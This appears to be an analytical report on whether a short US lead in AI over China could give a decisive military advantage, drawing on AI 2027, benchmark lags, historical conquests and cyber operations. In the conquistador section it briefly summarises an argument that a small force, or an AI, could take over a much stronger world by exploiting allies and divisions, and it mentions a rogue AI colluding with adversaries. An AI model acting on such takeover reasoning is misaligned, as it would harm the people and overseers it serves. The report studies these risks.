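Rivals may have less time to act than Buterin expected. In July 2025 he cited an estimate that the length of tasks AI can do was doubling about every seven months, and by late 2026 the reported doubling time was about half that. Defences also take time to install, even when an AI has designed them. A country three months behind could probably copy many of the leader's defences before the leader had built a large robot army, but one three years behind might still be designing them when the army arrived.

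## How large a lead over China the scenarios assume

The scenarios disagree on how far behind China will be. In *AI 2027*, China is only months behind, but AI research moves so fast that those months matter. Aschenbrenner thinks America could have a lead of years but would lose it if China stole its best models.

### From six months behind to two

*AI 2027* gives China about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026. According to its notes, that is equivalent to three million Nvidia H100 chips, twice as much as a year earlier. Of the 1.5 million H100 equivalents added that year, Huawei makes about 800,000, smugglers bring in 450,000, and legal imports supply the rest.

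DeepCent is then about six months behind OpenBrain, roughly level with OpenBrain's American competitors. China's leader decides to nationalise AI research. Companies start by sharing ideas, and over the next year their best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent. More than 80% of new chips go to a single site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. This makes up for much of the chip shortage. In August 2027 American companies together have seven times as much computing power as China, but it is divided among competitors, so OpenBrain has only twice as much as DeepCent.

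In AI 2027, Chinese leaders think they can probably steal a leading model from OpenBrain only once, because the company will notice and tighten its security. They therefore pass up Agent-1 and steal Agent-2 in February 2027. The thieves use an insider's credentials to copy roughly 4% of the model from each of about 25 servers in under two hours. Agent-2 can triple the pace of algorithmic research, so China's DeepCent can use it to build its own next model.

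By August, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. Its research multiplier is 10, compared with OpenBrain's 25, mainly because it has fewer chips.

In *AI 2027*, the US stays ahead even though its security fails at a critical time. Aschenbrenner is less sure that limited access to chips will hold China back, and his strongest military claims require a lead of years, so they depend on good security at American labs.

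### What two months are worth

At a multiplier of 25, OpenBrain makes 25 months of ordinary algorithmic progress in one calendar month, so a two-month lead amounts to 50 months of ordinary progress, or a little over four years. This is why officials on both sides of the story are so afraid of small gaps.

Even on *AI 2027*'s own numbers, though, 50 months is too high. DeepCent lacks the progress OpenBrain made in the last two months, and OpenBrain's multiplier was only 10 in June. If it rose steadily to 25 in August, it averaged 17.5 over those two months, which makes the gap 35 months.

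Since algorithms supply only about half of AI progress, a two-month lead is worth much less when growth in computing power is counted too:

| Research multiplier over the two months | Algorithmic progress in the lead | Total progress in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help from AI) | 2 months | 2 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 3 months |
| 10 | 20 months | 11 months |
| 17.5 | 35 months | 18.5 months |
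| 25 | 50 months | 26 months |

In August 2027, DeepCent is about a year and a half behind, measured at the normal rate of progress. Great powers have lived with bigger technological gaps, but this one is growing. With multipliers of 25 and 10, OpenBrain's total progress runs at 13 times the normal rate and DeepCent's at 5.5, which adds seven and a half months to the gap every calendar month. By December, when OpenBrain has superintelligence, the gap would be about four years, or more if OpenBrain's multiplier kept rising, as it does in the story.

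### What could shrink the lead

The multipliers are guesses, and they depend heavily on how much a shortage of chips slows research. Kokotajlo and Lifland already allow for bottlenecks. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. If the bottlenecks are worse than they think and the multiplier peaks at 5, a two-month lead is worth about six months of total progress.

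Diminishing returns would let the follower catch up. If research hit hard limits after another five to ten years of ordinary progress, as in *AI 2027*'s hypothetical example, OpenBrain would reach them in about two and a half to five months at a multiplier of 25. DeepCent, starting the full 50 months behind with a multiplier of 10, would need 11 to 17 months. It would arrive roughly 9 to 12 months after OpenBrain, at about the time the robot factories in the race ending reach a million units a month. DeepCent's algorithms would then be as good as OpenBrain's, though OpenBrain would still have more chips.

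That calculation holds DeepCent's multiplier at 10, but the multiplier would presumably rise as DeepCent's models improved. OpenBrain's went from 10 to 25 in two months. However, OpenBrain might find a new approach that gets past the limits, which would reopen the gap.

Another theft could close the gap at once, but *AI 2027* makes this hard. Agent-3 is a file of about ten terabytes, and OpenBrain closes many of the fast connections out of its datacentres, so a thief would need more than three months to copy it. DeepCent is only two months behind, so the file would be of little use by then. Research secrets are much easier to steal because many are simple enough to pass on in conversation, and one spy keeps sending them to Beijing until August.

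### The gap measured in 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. For each day since 2023, it calculated how long it had been since an American model first exceeded the score of that day's best Chinese model. This lag averaged seven months and ranged from four months to 14, with the maximum in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

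Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the lag of open models behind closed ones is a fair proxy for China's lag in more recent months. Epoch AI estimates that this lag averaged four months from January to May 2026, counting an open model as caught up if it is plausibly as good as the older closed one. The lag is six months if the open model has to score strictly higher.

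Government testers have found similar gaps. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind at hacking tasks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

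| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Best open and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 to 6 months | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | about 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |

*AI 2027*'s six months for mid-2026 looks like a good forecast, although the scenario compares the companies' best internal models and these tests mostly compare released ones. American companies don't always release their best models, so the true gap could be wider. Public benchmarks may also flatter open models. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares them with private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would turn Epoch's four months into nearly eight. (Some of the difference may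 arise because private testers run the open models through outside providers, which can make them perform worse.)

Hacking matters most here because it is Aschenbrenner's shortest route to a decisive advantage. The newest result is worse for China than the British figures suggest. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, a later model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test. But it couldn't complete the hardest stages of turning a browser flaw into a working attack.

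Claims of near parity measure the gap in performance rather than in time. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found a 2.7% difference in performance between the two countries' top models. A small difference in score can take months to make up. In April 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored about 5% below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch's index, but American companies had passed Kimi's score the previous November.

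President Trump's estimate is much larger. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he claims a lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", adding that some people say two. None of the 2026 tests found a gap that long. He may have been thinking of unreleased models or of chips, but a government that plans on a two-year lead could badly misjudge how much time it has if the actual lead is eight months.

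A lead of a given number of months also represents more progress than it used to. METR found that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled by October 2026, so a six-month lead over its Chinese competitors would be worth about a year of progress at the earlier rate. *AI 2027* describes this effect, but a year is still far less than 50 months.

### Is Beijing racing towards AGI?

In *AI 2027*, Chinese companies pool their secrets and send their chips to one guarded site as part of a nationalisation that begins in mid-2026 and takes about a year. China could therefore still follow a similar path a little late, but there was no public sign of it by November. Chinese companies were still competing openly. Z.ai, Alibaba and Moonshot all launched rival models within two weeks of one another in April, and Moonshot followed with Kimi K3 later in the year.

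Giving models away makes sense for companies that are behind and want customers, but it makes little sense as a way to seek a decisive military advantage, because the Pentagon can download the models too. Beijing's preference for Huawei's chips over Nvidia's also gives up computing power now for a stronger chip industry later.

Some evidence points to a smaller lead. The gap in hacking ability narrowed between 2025 and 2026. American officials are investigating alleged smuggling of advanced chips, which is how China gets some of its chips in *AI 2027*. When the United States restricted remote access to certain chips and servers on 16 November, China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* explains that the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in third countries' datacentres. Such access would give China computing power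 beyond *AI 2027*'s 12%, which counts only chips inside the country.

All of this would also be true of a government that wanted a strong AI industry and gave little thought to superintelligence. A government racing to build superintelligence would be more willing to sacrifice other goals for speed, by forcing companies to merge, taking chips from profitable uses or buying American hardware at Huawei's expense. So far Beijing has mostly done the opposite. The evidence fits commercial and industrial competition better than an all-out race to AGI, though a secret military project could exist alongside the public companies.

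Chinese leaders could also change their minds quickly. In the scenario, seeing American progress persuades them, and fear for China's nuclear forces could have the same effect. Evidence like METR's report on Anthropic might persuade them.

### Talks between the two governments

In September 2026, after a three-day summit in Washington, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name is a little misleading, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general; he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. China's foreign ministry calls them the China-US AI Dialogue. Neither government has announced negotiations about AI that surpasses humans at everything.

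Trump and Xi Jinping met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for the two countries to work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough.

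American aims for the talks are modest. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* quotes Scott Bessent's warning against illusions about the two countries' differences. He wanted the talks to prevent misunderstandings, share methods for testing advanced models and set up a direct line for serious incidents. The line could be useful because, as the researcher Christopher LaRoche points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, if a company's AI agents accidentally broke into Chinese infrastructure, Washington would have no clear way to convince Beijing that China wasn't under attack. The same doubt could arise if one side suspected the other of sabotaging its datacentres.

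Trump promised in September not to put "brakes" on American AI. He has suggested that the US could sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. He apparently expects to trade with China while keeping it behind the US. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, but considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

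The talks are weak evidence against the race story. The US and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles for decades. *AI 2027* also includes diplomacy, but its American President turns down China's offers because he thinks he is winning. However, Chinese diplomats in the story are still making no progress in August 2027, and the real governments agreed on a channel almost a year earlier than that. If the channel works, it could make an accidental war less likely during an intelligence explosion.

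### From a lead in models to a lead in weapons

Every figure so far compares AI models, but a country with the better model can still field new weapons later than its rival. Suppose the US gets superintelligence four months before China and needs 24 months to design, build and deploy a new generation of drones. If China can do the same work in 18 months, it will deploy its drones two months before the US does.

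China might well build new equipment faster than the US. According to Caixin Global's summary of Stanford's index, the US leads in private investment and the number of leading models, while China leads in robots. How quickly each army can absorb new equipment also matters. Faster manufacturing could cancel out a short US lead in AI unless that lead kept widening.

Cyberweapons are the exception because they don't have to be built in factories. A country whose AI is a few months ahead at hacking could use that lead almost immediately, until its rival fixes the flaws being exploited. A short lead in models therefore supports forecasts of early cyberattacks much better than forecasts of early robot armies.

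### How to tell which story fits

The clearest sign of a race would be a change in how Chinese companies behave. If they stopped publishing their best models and the state moved their staff and most new chips into one project, *AI 2027*'s account would look right, even if this happened a year late. A site with several gigawatts of power would be hard to hide from satellites. Continued open releases by rival companies and continued pressure to buy Huawei's chips would point to ordinary competition.

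The lag in months doesn't show whether a short lead is becoming decisive, because it could stay at six months while the gap in ability grew enormously. The gap in capability scores is more informative. At the end of 2025 the best American model was about nine points ahead of the best Chinese one on Epoch's index, and from January to May 2026 closed models were about eight points ahead of open ones. If an intelligence explosion were giving the US the kind of lead that *AI 2027* describes, the gap in scores should start to grow quickly, but by May it hadn't.

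## Historical cases used to argue that a small lead is enough

Nobody has ever fought a war with superintelligence, so people who expect a short lead to decide one look to history for support. They mostly use the Gulf War of 1991, the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 1500s, and the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. How well these cases support a forecast about AI depends on four things:

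- how many years of technology separated the two sides
- how long the leader took to field its better weapons
- what besides technology decided the outcome
- whether the loser could retaliate.

### The Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out early the next year. Aschenbrenner uses this example because Iraq looked strong on paper. He says it had the world's fourth-largest army, at least as many troops, tanks and guns as the coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. Attackers normally want to outnumber an entrenched defender by three or even five to one, yet the ground war took 100 hours. He counts 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead, and 31 coalition tanks lost against more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. He credits the coalition's guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights with a longer range at night and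 through dust. He writes that none of this was "godlike" but that it was completely decisive.

Aschenbrenner's figure for Iraqi deaths may be much too high. In *The Perfect Enemy*, the political scientist John Mueller argues that Iraq's forces were far smaller than the US military claimed, and that probably no more than a few thousand Iraqi soldiers died. On Aschenbrenner's figures, between 68 and 171 Iraqis died for each coalition soldier killed. If 3,000 Iraqis died, the ratio would be about 10 to 1. The coalition still won easily, but against a weaker army than the one he describes.

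His estimate of a 20 to 30 year lead is reasonable for much of that army, since many Iraqi tanks were 1950s designs. But Iraq's best tank, the T-72, was only about a dozen years older than the American M1A1, and the units that had it still lost badly.

The coalition's advantage in the Gulf War had taken a long time to build. According to the historian Malkasian, American aircraft got laser-guided bombs only near the end of the Vietnam War, and the US acquired them in larger numbers during the 1970s and 1980s. They changed opinions of air power in 1991, roughly 20 years after they first appeared. A country with superintelligence might move much faster, but the Gulf War isn't evidence of that, because the coalition fought it with weapons that had been in production for years.

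### Biddle's explanation: mistakes that new weapons could punish

"Victory Misunderstood" (1996), by the defence analyst Stephen Biddle, argues that technology alone can't explain why the coalition lost so few people in the 1991 Gulf War. US Marines, for example, fought in older M60 tanks and also had very low losses. Biddle thought the losses were low because the coalition's new weapons interacted with its large advantage in skill.

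Iraqi crews often piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand didn't stop American shells, and it showed gunners where to aim. Units also failed to post lookouts far enough forward, so attackers surprised them. An army can survive mistakes like these against older weapons, but the Iraqis lost whole formations in minutes to tank crews who could see through dust and hit targets at long range.

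Biddle concluded that if the Iraqis had made fewer mistakes, coalition losses would probably have reached or exceeded prewar forecasts, despite the new weapons. But without those weapons, coalition losses wouldn't have been so low, even if the Iraqis had made the same mistakes. He described the technology's main effect as "a new ability to exploit mistakes", a phrase that appears in The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018).

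In The Dupuy Institute's *Technology And The Human Factor In War* (2018), which reproduces a 1997 essay, the military historian Trevor Dupuy sides with those who consider better training, skill and dedication the main reason for the huge margin of victory. Rochlin and Demchak describe warnings that the conditions were unusually favourable, and that after the first few days of air combat the war looked more like a structured training exercise than a contest.

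Biddle's article also drew replies from Daryl Press, from Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts, and from Keaney (1997), in *The Linkage of Air and Ground Power in the Future of Conflict*. Biddle defended his explanation in the Institute for Defense Analyses' *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997). The air campaign is an obvious problem for his explanation, because aircraft had bombed Iraqi troops for more than five weeks before the ground war began, and many soldiers had deserted. If the bombing had already broken the army, technology deserves more of the credit and skill on the ground less.

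Biddle's best evidence against this is that some units of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, did stand and fight, and coalition troops still easily defeated them. Both explanations may be right, since bombing helps explain why so many Iraqis gave up, and poor skill helps explain why those who fought did so little damage.

Biddle's argument doesn't clearly favour either side of the debate about AI. If Agent-5 commanded an army, as the US military lets it do in *AI 2027*, it might make few mistakes and notice all of the enemy's. Its owner would then lead in both skill and technology, the combination that worked in 1991. But a rival whose AI is only a few months behind would also make fewer mistakes than Iraq did, so better technology would give much less of an advantage. The Diplomat suggests that China's army may have missed this lesson about skill. Its documents on the Gulf War mention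 the need for better personnel, but mainly stress joint operations, in which the army, navy and air force fight to a single plan.

Iraq also had very little ability to retaliate. It fired missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia but had no nuclear weapons. If it had, it might have kept Kuwait. The coalition freed Kuwait and stopped, leaving Saddam Hussein in power for another 12 years. So even this victory falls short of a decisive military advantage over a great power.

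Aschenbrenner adds a newer example, in which Israel and its allies intercepted "99%" of about 300 missiles fired by Iran. That is excellent protection against ordinary explosives, but if the missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the three or so that got through would each have destroyed a city.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that if only one country had superintelligence, it could overpower its rivals as completely as the Spanish conquistadors overpowered the Aztecs. Aschenbrenner makes the same comparison and links to an essay that argues for it at length, Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Kokotajlo wrote it for the research group AI Impacts in 2020, five years before *AI 2027*.

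He was arguing about something slightly different. Some of his colleagues believed that an AI would need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take it over. Kokotajlo thinks history shows otherwise, and tells three stories:

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he conquered Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital, which had more than 200,000 people when he arrived.
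- Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He ambushed the emperor at a meeting, took him hostage and used him to control the empire.
- Afonso de Albuquerque helped plan Portugal's seizure of the main ports of the Indian Ocean in 1506, and had largely completed it by 1513. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers.

Kokotajlo thinks the Spanish and Portuguese had better technology than their opponents, but "not that much better". He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He thinks they would have lacked the necessary experience. The Spanish and Portuguese had done this sort of thing before, so they knew whom to befriend, when to break a promise and how to exploit a hostage, while their opponents had never met anyone like them.

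He acknowledges that he isn't a historian and that he started from encyclopedia articles, though he later read several books on the subject and stood by his conclusions.

The claim that the technological gap was small seems wrong for the Americas. People in Europe and Asia had fought with iron weapons and cavalry for more than 2,000 years, and the Aztecs and Incas had neither. Measured in years, that gap was far larger than the one in the Gulf War. Kokotajlo is right that armoured Spaniards could still be killed and that they had little gunpowder, but only Afonso had a small technological lead. His enemies sometimes had more cannons, although Portuguese ships, armour and guns were somewhat better.

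Afonso is also the conqueror who took the least. He wanted to hold strategic ports and never tried to conquer the empires behind them. A country whose small lead in AI gave it that kind of victory might win control of some sea lanes or an island, but its rival would survive.

### Native allies and smallpox

By Kokotajlo's figures, Spaniards made up roughly 1% of the army that took Tenochtitlán, with about 1,000 Spanish troops fighting alongside 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors in the final assault. The Spaniards' most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a city that was already hostile to the Aztecs. Pizarro also found allies in the Inca Empire, which was just coming out of a civil war. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, a textbook account, lists these internal divisions alongside Spanish boldness, firepower and horses.

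The role of disease is more disputed. According to Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, smallpox killed thousands in Tenochtitlán in 1521 and helped Cortés take the city as much as military resources and strategy did. In Peru, an epidemic had killed the previous emperor and his heir, which set off the civil war.

Kokotajlo thinks disease made less difference. He points out that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had already taken their emperor hostage and fought his way out of the capital. It also killed Cortés's native allies, and the Spaniards still had to fight a huge army to take the city. He argues that Cortés would have been heavily outnumbered even if disease had reduced Aztec strength by 90%.

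But losing 90% of a population can reduce its strength by much more than 90%. Commanders die, nobody harvests the crops, and survivors may not know whom to obey. Afonso won without an epidemic, which shows that disease wasn't always necessary, but he was trying to do much less. Cortés and Pizarro seem to have exploited societies in crisis. An AI-armed country would probably need its rival to be in a similar crisis, or would have to cause one.

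Kokotajlo also says that the conquistadors had few failed attempts, but some of their failures were famous. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez, who had earlier led the expedition sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four are known to have survived. Afonso himself failed to capture Aden in 1513. Small forces look much less reliable when these expeditions are counted.

The conquests weren't always quick either. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor within months of arriving, but Kokotajlo dates complete Spanish control of the region to 1572, 40 years later. The conquistadors also brought weapons that European armies had been making and using for generations, so they didn't have to design new ones or wait for a factory to produce them. Neither the Aztecs nor the Incas could send an army to Spain.

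The comparison with Mexico fits some parts of *AI 2027* better than it fits the robot armies. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that American defence officials worry less about what a rogue AI could do alone than about what it could do with America's adversaries, just as Cortés destroyed Tenochtitlán with mostly native armies. Similarly, China's own AI and Chinese protesters carry out most of the coup in the slowdown ending. An attacker needs fewer weapons if it can find allies inside its rival, which requires the rival to be divided.

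### The American nuclear monopoly

Aschenbrenner compares the arrival of superintelligence to the start of the atomic era and predicts that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union did much as it liked in Eastern Europe. It backed a communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June it blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but the blockade lasted until the following May, by which time it was clearly failing because an airlift was supplying the city.

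The first bombs came into use extremely fast. The US tested one in July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima three weeks later. It took far longer to build enough of them for a war against a country as large as the Soviet Union. Figures that the US government later declassified put the stockpile at the end of each year at:

| Year | American atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
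| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

Having atomic bombs did not guarantee that the United States could drop them on Soviet targets. A team of about 40 people needed two days to assemble one bomb. In 1948, only around 30 bombers could carry them. These couldn't fly from America to most Soviet targets and back, so they needed bases in places like Britain. They would then have had to get past Soviet fighters.

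In May 1949, a military committee led by General Hubert Harmon examined a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender or prevent its army from advancing into Western Europe and the Middle East. So although Moscow couldn't bomb American cities, it could retaliate against America's allies. A country with the first few superhuman weapons could be in the same position if its rival had a large conventional army nearby.

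The American nuclear monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. TIME describes this as parity after roughly four years, which overstates the Soviet position. In 1950 the Soviets had perhaps five bombs, and the Americans had about 300. The American lead in usable weapons was therefore larger after the monopoly than during most of it. A lead in AI could follow the same pattern, with the biggest military advantage coming only after the rival has caught up in the laboratory.

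Soviet scientists built an atomic bomb partly from stolen designs, and sooner than Washington expected. Two months before their first test in 1949, the CIA had given mid-1953 as the most likely date. American officials quickly learned of their mistake because weather aircraft carrying paper filters picked up radioactive dust, as the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes. The paper predicts that a rival's progress in AI will be much harder to judge, since a new model doesn't produce fallout that others can detect.

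### Did Washington simply choose not to win?

People who think a short lead could be decisive have a good reply, which is that the United States may have been able to dominate the Soviet Union but chose not to try. It sent most of its wartime army home and didn't rush to build bombs. Its stockpile grew from 13 bombs to 170 in two years, which suggests that it could have had a large one sooner. In 1946 it even offered to put atomic energy under international control, on terms that Moscow rejected.

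Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Much of what Russell said was about threatening war to make Moscow accept international control, but he seemed willing to carry out the threat. They add that the US seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The US carried out neither attack.

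Moral reluctance was probably part of the reason. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* describes a nuclear taboo, meaning that leaders in both countries understood what these weapons did and had serious humanitarian objections to using them. Those objections might matter less if AI could disable a rival's forces without killing millions of people, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner expects.

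American choices can't explain everything, though. The Harmon committee studied what would happen if the US did attack, and still didn't expect the Soviet Union to surrender. Even if the US had built bombs twice as fast, it would have needed more bombers, overseas bases and some way to stop the Soviet army. A ruthless American government might have won a terrible war in 1949 or the early 1950s, but it couldn't have counted on winning quickly.

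A rival can also exploit restraint. In late 1950 China had no nuclear weapons, but it sent its army against American troops in Korea and fought them to a stalemate. Its leaders bet correctly that the US wouldn't use the bomb there. A country with a lead in AI would face the same problem if it had a devastating weapon it was reluctant to use.

### How large the gaps really were

| Case | Technological gap | Time to field the advantage | What else mattered | Could the loser retaliate? |
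|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | about 12 to 30 years | about 20 years for guided bombs | Iraqi mistakes, coalition training | Only with a few missiles |
| Mexico, 1519–21 | more than 2,000 years in iron and cavalry | None, weapons already in use | Native allies, smallpox | Not against Spain |
| Peru, from 1532 | more than 2,000 years in iron and cavalry | None, weapons already in use | Civil war, smallpox, a captured emperor | Not against Spain |
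| Indian Ocean ports, 1506–13 | Small | None, ships already in use | Local allies, experience, limited aims | Against the ports, but not Portugal |
| Nuclear monopoly, 1945–49 | 4 years | 3 weeks for the first bombs, about 4 years for 170 | American restraint, the Soviet army | Yes, against Western Europe |

These cases are good evidence that a large gap in fielded weapons can be decisive, especially against a badly trained or divided opponent, but poor evidence that a small gap can be. The shortest gap here that anyone has measured in years is the four-year US nuclear monopoly, and it didn't give the US control over the Soviet Union. Afonso's small lead won only ports. No loser in the table could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

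For a six-month lead to match the technological gap of 20 to 30 years in the Gulf War, military technology would have to advance 40 to 60 times as fast as usual. The research multiplier in *AI 2027* reaches 25 by August 2027, but it measures progress in AI algorithms, not military technology. If production and training don't speed up as much, the leader will have designs that are 20 years ahead, but its army will still use the old equipment.

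The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* calls a lead of three to six months "effectively meaningless" for military purposes, because armed forces need years to put a new model to use. That has been true of armies so far, but it could be wrong about an intelligence explosion and may already be wrong about software. The strongest argument that a short lead is enough therefore depends on a weapon that its owner can use as soon as AI has designed it, which none of the winners in the historical cases had.

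## Whether a cyber attack alone could disarm a great power

In the scenarios, cyber attack is the fastest way for AI to have a military effect because it needs no factories. In *AI 2027*, American officials worry in August 2027 that a six-month lead in AI might be enough to leave an opponent "blind and defenseless".

To leave a great power literally blind and defenceless, a cyber attack would have to disable its radars, satellites and communications, and also stop its weapons from working, including nuclear ones. Because the attack would act through computer networks alone, it would leave most of the weapons intact, and they would work again once engineers had repaired the computers. The attacker would therefore have to destroy the weapons or force a surrender before then.

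### What happens in AI 2027

Nobody disarms a great power by cyber attack alone in either ending of AI 2027. The 25% slowdown of DeepCent in the slowdown ending is weak evidence of what a lead can do, because the two sides' AI is about equal by then. The race ending is a better test. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a background paper for the scenario, estimates each side's hacking horizon, its 50% time horizon for hacking tasks, measured in the working time of a team of five top professionals.

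| Date in the race ending | OpenBrain's hacking horizon | DeepCent's hacking horizon | US advantage | Slowdown of DeepCent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 5 hours | 2 hours | 2.5 times | 2% |
| April 2027 | 24 hours | 10 hours | 2.4 times | 3% |
| August 2027 | 400 hours | 100 hours | 4 times | 10% |
| December 2027 | 200,000 hours | 4,000 hours | 50 times | 40% |

A task of 200,000 hours would take that team about 100 ordinary working years. Yet DeepCent's research multiplier is still 200 in December, though it would have been about 333 without the sabotage.

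Dean thinks China avoids a much worse result only because it isolates its networks and staff so thoroughly. Nuclear forces have taken similar precautions for decades, so DeepCent's case is a fair guide to how a well-protected target might cope.

The estimates are weakly supported because they draw on a poll of about ten people at a security workshop. The participants judged how much better American hacking AI would have to be for sabotage to add a month to the US lead within three months. Their answer was about 23 times better, which Dean treats as a range of 10 to 50.

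### Four effects of very different difficulty

A cyber attack can steal data, disrupt civilian systems, degrade armed forces for hours or days, or disable nuclear command for long enough to matter. These need very different amounts of access, knowledge and luck:

| Effect | Access needed | Knowledge of isolated systems | Does everything have to fail at once? | Can the attacker tell that it worked? |
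|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing data | One way in | Usually little | No | Yes, it has the data |
| Disrupting civilian systems | Networks that are often online | Some, for industrial equipment | No | Yes, the outages are public |
| Degrading forces | Military or contractors' networks | A lot | Roughly, and in time for the fighting | Partly |
| Disabling nuclear command | Several separate, isolated systems | Nearly complete | Yes, and they have to stay down | Hardly at all |

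Hackers who fail to steal something can often try again, but an attack on nuclear command has to work the first time, because the victim may retaliate if part of the attack fails. Nuclear powers also keep several ways to send a launch order, so that they can still launch if one fails. The attacker has to break all of them, including any used only in wartime.

Cutting a British missile submarine off from London wouldn't necessarily stop it from firing. Each one carries a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case a nuclear attack has destroyed the government.

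Old and unusual equipment also makes an attack harder. The US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in part of its nuclear command network until 2019. A superintelligence might work out a lot about such a system from stolen documents, but someone would have to steal them first, and any mistake in them could ruin the attack.

The hardest requirement may be confidence that the attack works. A missile submarine on patrol stays almost completely silent whether or not an attack has disabled it, so the attacker's leaders would have to risk their own cities without knowing if the attack had succeeded. Testing the attack beforehand on the real system would risk revealing it to the rival, who would then fix the flaw.

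### What past cyber operations achieved

The best-known government operations caused real damage, but their victims recovered:

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, 2009–10 | About four years | Damaged about 1,000 uranium centrifuges | Months |
| Ukrainian power grid, December 2015 | Several months | Cut power to about 230,000 customers | Up to six hours |
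| NotPetya, Ukraine and beyond, June 2017 | At least two months | Wiped computers worldwide, at a cost of about $10 billion | Days to weeks |
| Viasat, Ukraine and Europe, February 2022 | Not public | Disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems | Weeks |

Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, is the closest precedent for attacking an isolated military target. Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz had no internet connection, so the attackers had to get the worm inside another way. They also needed detailed knowledge of the equipment, and reportedly practised on centrifuges of the same type. The attack damaged perhaps a ninth of the plant's centrifuges. Iran replaced them, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

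About an hour before its troops invaded Ukraine, Russia disabled the modems of Viasat, a satellite internet company whose network the Ukrainian armed forces used. The attack also cut remote monitoring of 5,800 German wind turbines. But Ukrainian forces had other ways to communicate, and Russia failed to take Kyiv. Although the attack was well timed and disrupted military communications, it gained Russia little because its army couldn't exploit the disruption.

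These cases might underestimate what AI could do. Much of Stuxnet's preparation was probably design and testing, which a superhuman AI could finish much faster. AI could also attack thousands of targets at once, whereas a government today has to choose a few. But it would have more trouble shortening the wait for someone to carry software into an isolated building, and the victim's own AI could speed up recovery.

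### What AI could do by late 2026

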